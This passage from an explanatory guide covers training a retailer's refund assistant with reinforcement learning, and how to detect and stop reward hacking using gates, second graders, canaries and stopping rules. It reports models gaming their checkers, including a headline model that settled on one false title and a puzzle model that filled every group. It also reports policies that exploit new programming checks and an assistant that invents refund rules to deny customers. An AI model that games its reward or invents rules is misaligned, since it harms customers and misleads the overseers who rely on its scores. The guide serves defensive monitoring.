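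New verdicts correct only the mistakes that managers notice. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. If that happens, each new round of verdicts may reinforce the wrong answers, which is another reason for managers to keep the order record and refund policy open as they judge.

### Checkers that the reward model cannot overrule

Kyle Corbitt of OpenPipe, a company that trains agents, built a reward model from the votes that articles received on Hacker News, a technology forum, and used it to train a policy to write headlines. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) reports that the headlines improved for about 1,000 steps. At around step 1,200 the reward jumped because the policy had begun to give every article the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce". This title probably would have attracted votes, as the reward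 model predicted. Corbitt solved the problem by adding a judge that checked titles for claims the article did not support.

If a company only subtracts a penalty when a reply fails such a check, that reply can still get the highest reward. The earlier reward model scored the invented clause at 1.1 and the helpful link at 0.8, so subtracting 0.2 for the false clause still leaves it ahead, 0.9 to 0.8. A gate, like those that Thomson Reuters uses, gives any reply that fails the check the lowest possible reward, so the reward model ranks only the replies that pass. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so a gate that returns zero might give a failed reply a higher reward than one that passes. The retailer should first convert the scores to a range from 0 to 1, as PAR does.

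Gates also have weaknesses. If all 16 replies to a prompt fail the gate, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A badly written gate can reject good replies, and the reward model's score can't reverse the rejection. Models can also exploit checkers. One of Corbitt's colleagues trained a model on Connections, a word puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. After about 40 steps, the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to put every word in every group, which earned a perfect score because the checker didn't test group size.

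The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. The retailer should therefore use gates only for a few rules that a program can check reliably, such as whether a cited clause exists and whether the reply promises money before the photograph arrives.

### Watching a training run

Both of Corbitt's examples looked like successes on a graph of the training reward. To tell a real improvement from an exploit, a company needs measurements that are not used in training.

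The cheapest way to detect reward hacking is to add a second grader. After every few dozen updates, it scores the policy's replies to a fixed set of questions, and the company plots the average score beside the training reward. If the training reward rises while the second grader's score levels off or falls, the policy may be exploiting the first grader. The two graders should have as little in common as possible. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models could overestimate the policy's quality, while a language model from another family, prompted to act as a judge, revealed more reward hacking. The retailer could use a judge from a different developer and include the refund policy in its prompt.

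*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a more controlled version for programming. The group graded solutions with both a deliberately exploitable checker and a secure one, and used the difference between their scores as a measure of hacking. Some of the difference came from genuine attempts that were faulty but still passed the weaker checker. A gap between graders is therefore a reason to read the replies before deciding that the policy is cheating. EleutherAI also proposes "canaries", easily exploited problems that a developer adds to its test set to see whether the policy exploits them. The retailer's canaries could be complaints that the assistant could easily dispose of by inventing a deadline.

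Experts provide a more reliable check. A few managers who don't label training data can compare replies from the current policy with those from an earlier one, without knowing which is which. The questions the policies answer should stay the same throughout, since easier ones could make the policy appear to improve. Thomson Reuters fixed its validation tasks before training and balanced them by difficulty and topic.

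Somebody should also read samples at regular intervals, and immediately after any sudden jump in reward. Reading 60 random replies gives a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that affects one reply in 20, but only a 45% chance if it affects one in 100. The highest-scoring replies should be read separately because exploits tend to be more common among them. It also helps to graph simple measures each week, since average reply length or the share of replies containing lists would have revealed several of the exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

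Graphing each part of the reward separately is better than graphing one combined score, which could easily hide a decline in one part. During the first stage of Thomson's reinforcement learning, most rewards rose steadily, but the drafting reward rose and then lost some of its gain near the end of the smaller model's run.

Testing on live traffic comes after the offline checks because its mistakes reach customers. The retailer could give the new assistant to a random tenth of customers and keep the old one for the rest. It should compare the two using a measure that was never part of the reward, such as whether customers owed a refund received it within two weeks. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows the danger of relying on users' approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it.

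### A stopping rule for the refund assistant

The retailer should write its stopping rule before training begins, when nobody has yet become attached to a rising graph. Its run of 10,000 prompts and five passes takes 500 steps if each step uses 100 prompts. These limits would suit a run of that length:

| Check | How often | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The second grader scores replies to 500 fixed questions | Every 50 steps | If its average falls twice in a row while the training reward rises, the managers make their next comparison immediately |
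| A member of staff reads 60 random replies and the 20 highest-scoring ones | Every 50 steps | Training pauses if two or more of the random replies state a refund rule that doesn't exist |
| Managers compare 200 pairs of replies from the current policy and the best checkpoint so far | Every 100 steps | Training stops if the current policy wins less than 43% of the time, or gets between 43% and 57% twice in a row |

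If the current policy wins more than 57% of the comparisons, it becomes the best checkpoint and training continues. The limits come from the margin of error, about seven percentage points for 200 comparisons. Two results in the middle range mean that 200 more steps have brought no clear improvement, so the added risk of exploitation is hard to justify. Stopping at that point will sometimes end a run that is improving slowly. Five rounds of comparisons at $600 each cost $3,000, a tenth of what the retailer spent building its reward model.

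The limit on invented rules would catch the false refusals from the earlier example. Once they reached one customer in eight, a sample of 60 replies would almost certainly contain at least two. At one reply in 20, the chance of finding at least two would be 81%. The retailer could also have a program check every reply for non-existent clauses, but it might miss invented rules that don't look like citations, which reading can find.

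### When the reward rises and expert ratings fall

If the managers' ratings fall while the training reward rises, the retailer should stop the run and return to the best checkpoint. It should then check that the measurements are sound. Managers can re-rate some earlier replies in case their standards have changed, and the retailer can rescore an old set of replies in case a vendor has updated the grader.

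The retailer should next read the replies that scored highest but that managers rejected. If they contain a false statement that a program can detect, the retailer should add a gate. If they are vague, padded or too apologetic, managers should label several hundred new pairs from the current policy, and the retailer should refit the reward model on the old and new verdicts. If the replies do exactly what the labels reward, such as keeping tickets closed, the retailer has to change the labels.

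Training should then restart from the supervised version of the policy, which Wolf and colleagues found to be the most robust choice. Experiments by EleutherAI suggest another reason to do this. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of programming exploit and tested them on 13 others. Without being asked to look for exploits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. Some models that learn to exploit one flaw in a grader can therefore go on to exploit new ones, so repairing the original flaw may not be enough.

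Raising the penalty coefficient β and continuing training may only slow the damage, because the policy has already learned the exploit and the reward model still overrates it. This approach does avoid the need for new labels.

### Whether the stopping measure becomes a target

If the retailer keeps the checkpoint that managers rate highest, their ratings become a target too, and the retailer may select the policy that best exploits flaws in the managers' judgment.

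The objection is correct, but choosing between checkpoints applies far less pressure than training does. Under the formula for best-of-n selection, picking the best of five responses gives a KL divergence of log 5 − 4/5, or about 0.8, while picking the best of 12,500 gives about 8.4. Choosing one of five checkpoints is similarly weak selection. Reinforcement learning makes hundreds of updates, each of which strengthens whatever the grader scores too highly. The managers' ratings never update the policy, so they can favour an exploit only if training has already produced it.

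Even weak selection makes the chosen checkpoint look better than it is. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and managers compare each with the starting policy 200 times. The highest of the five win rates will exceed the true rate by about four percentage points on average, just by luck. This doesn't harm customers, because the chosen checkpoint is as good as the others, but it exaggerates the benefit of training. The retailer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on 200 new questions.

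Comparing only a few checkpoints gives less protection against reward hacking if the managers who choose between them share the reward model's flaw. If both prefer confident replies, training will produce many of them and the managers will choose the checkpoint that has the most. Selection pressure also accumulates. A retailer that tries 50 training recipes and judges them all on the same questions is choosing from hundreds of checkpoints, and its staff will gradually learn which changes do well on those questions. It should replace the questions regularly and keep a separate set that it uses only once, to decide whether to release the model.
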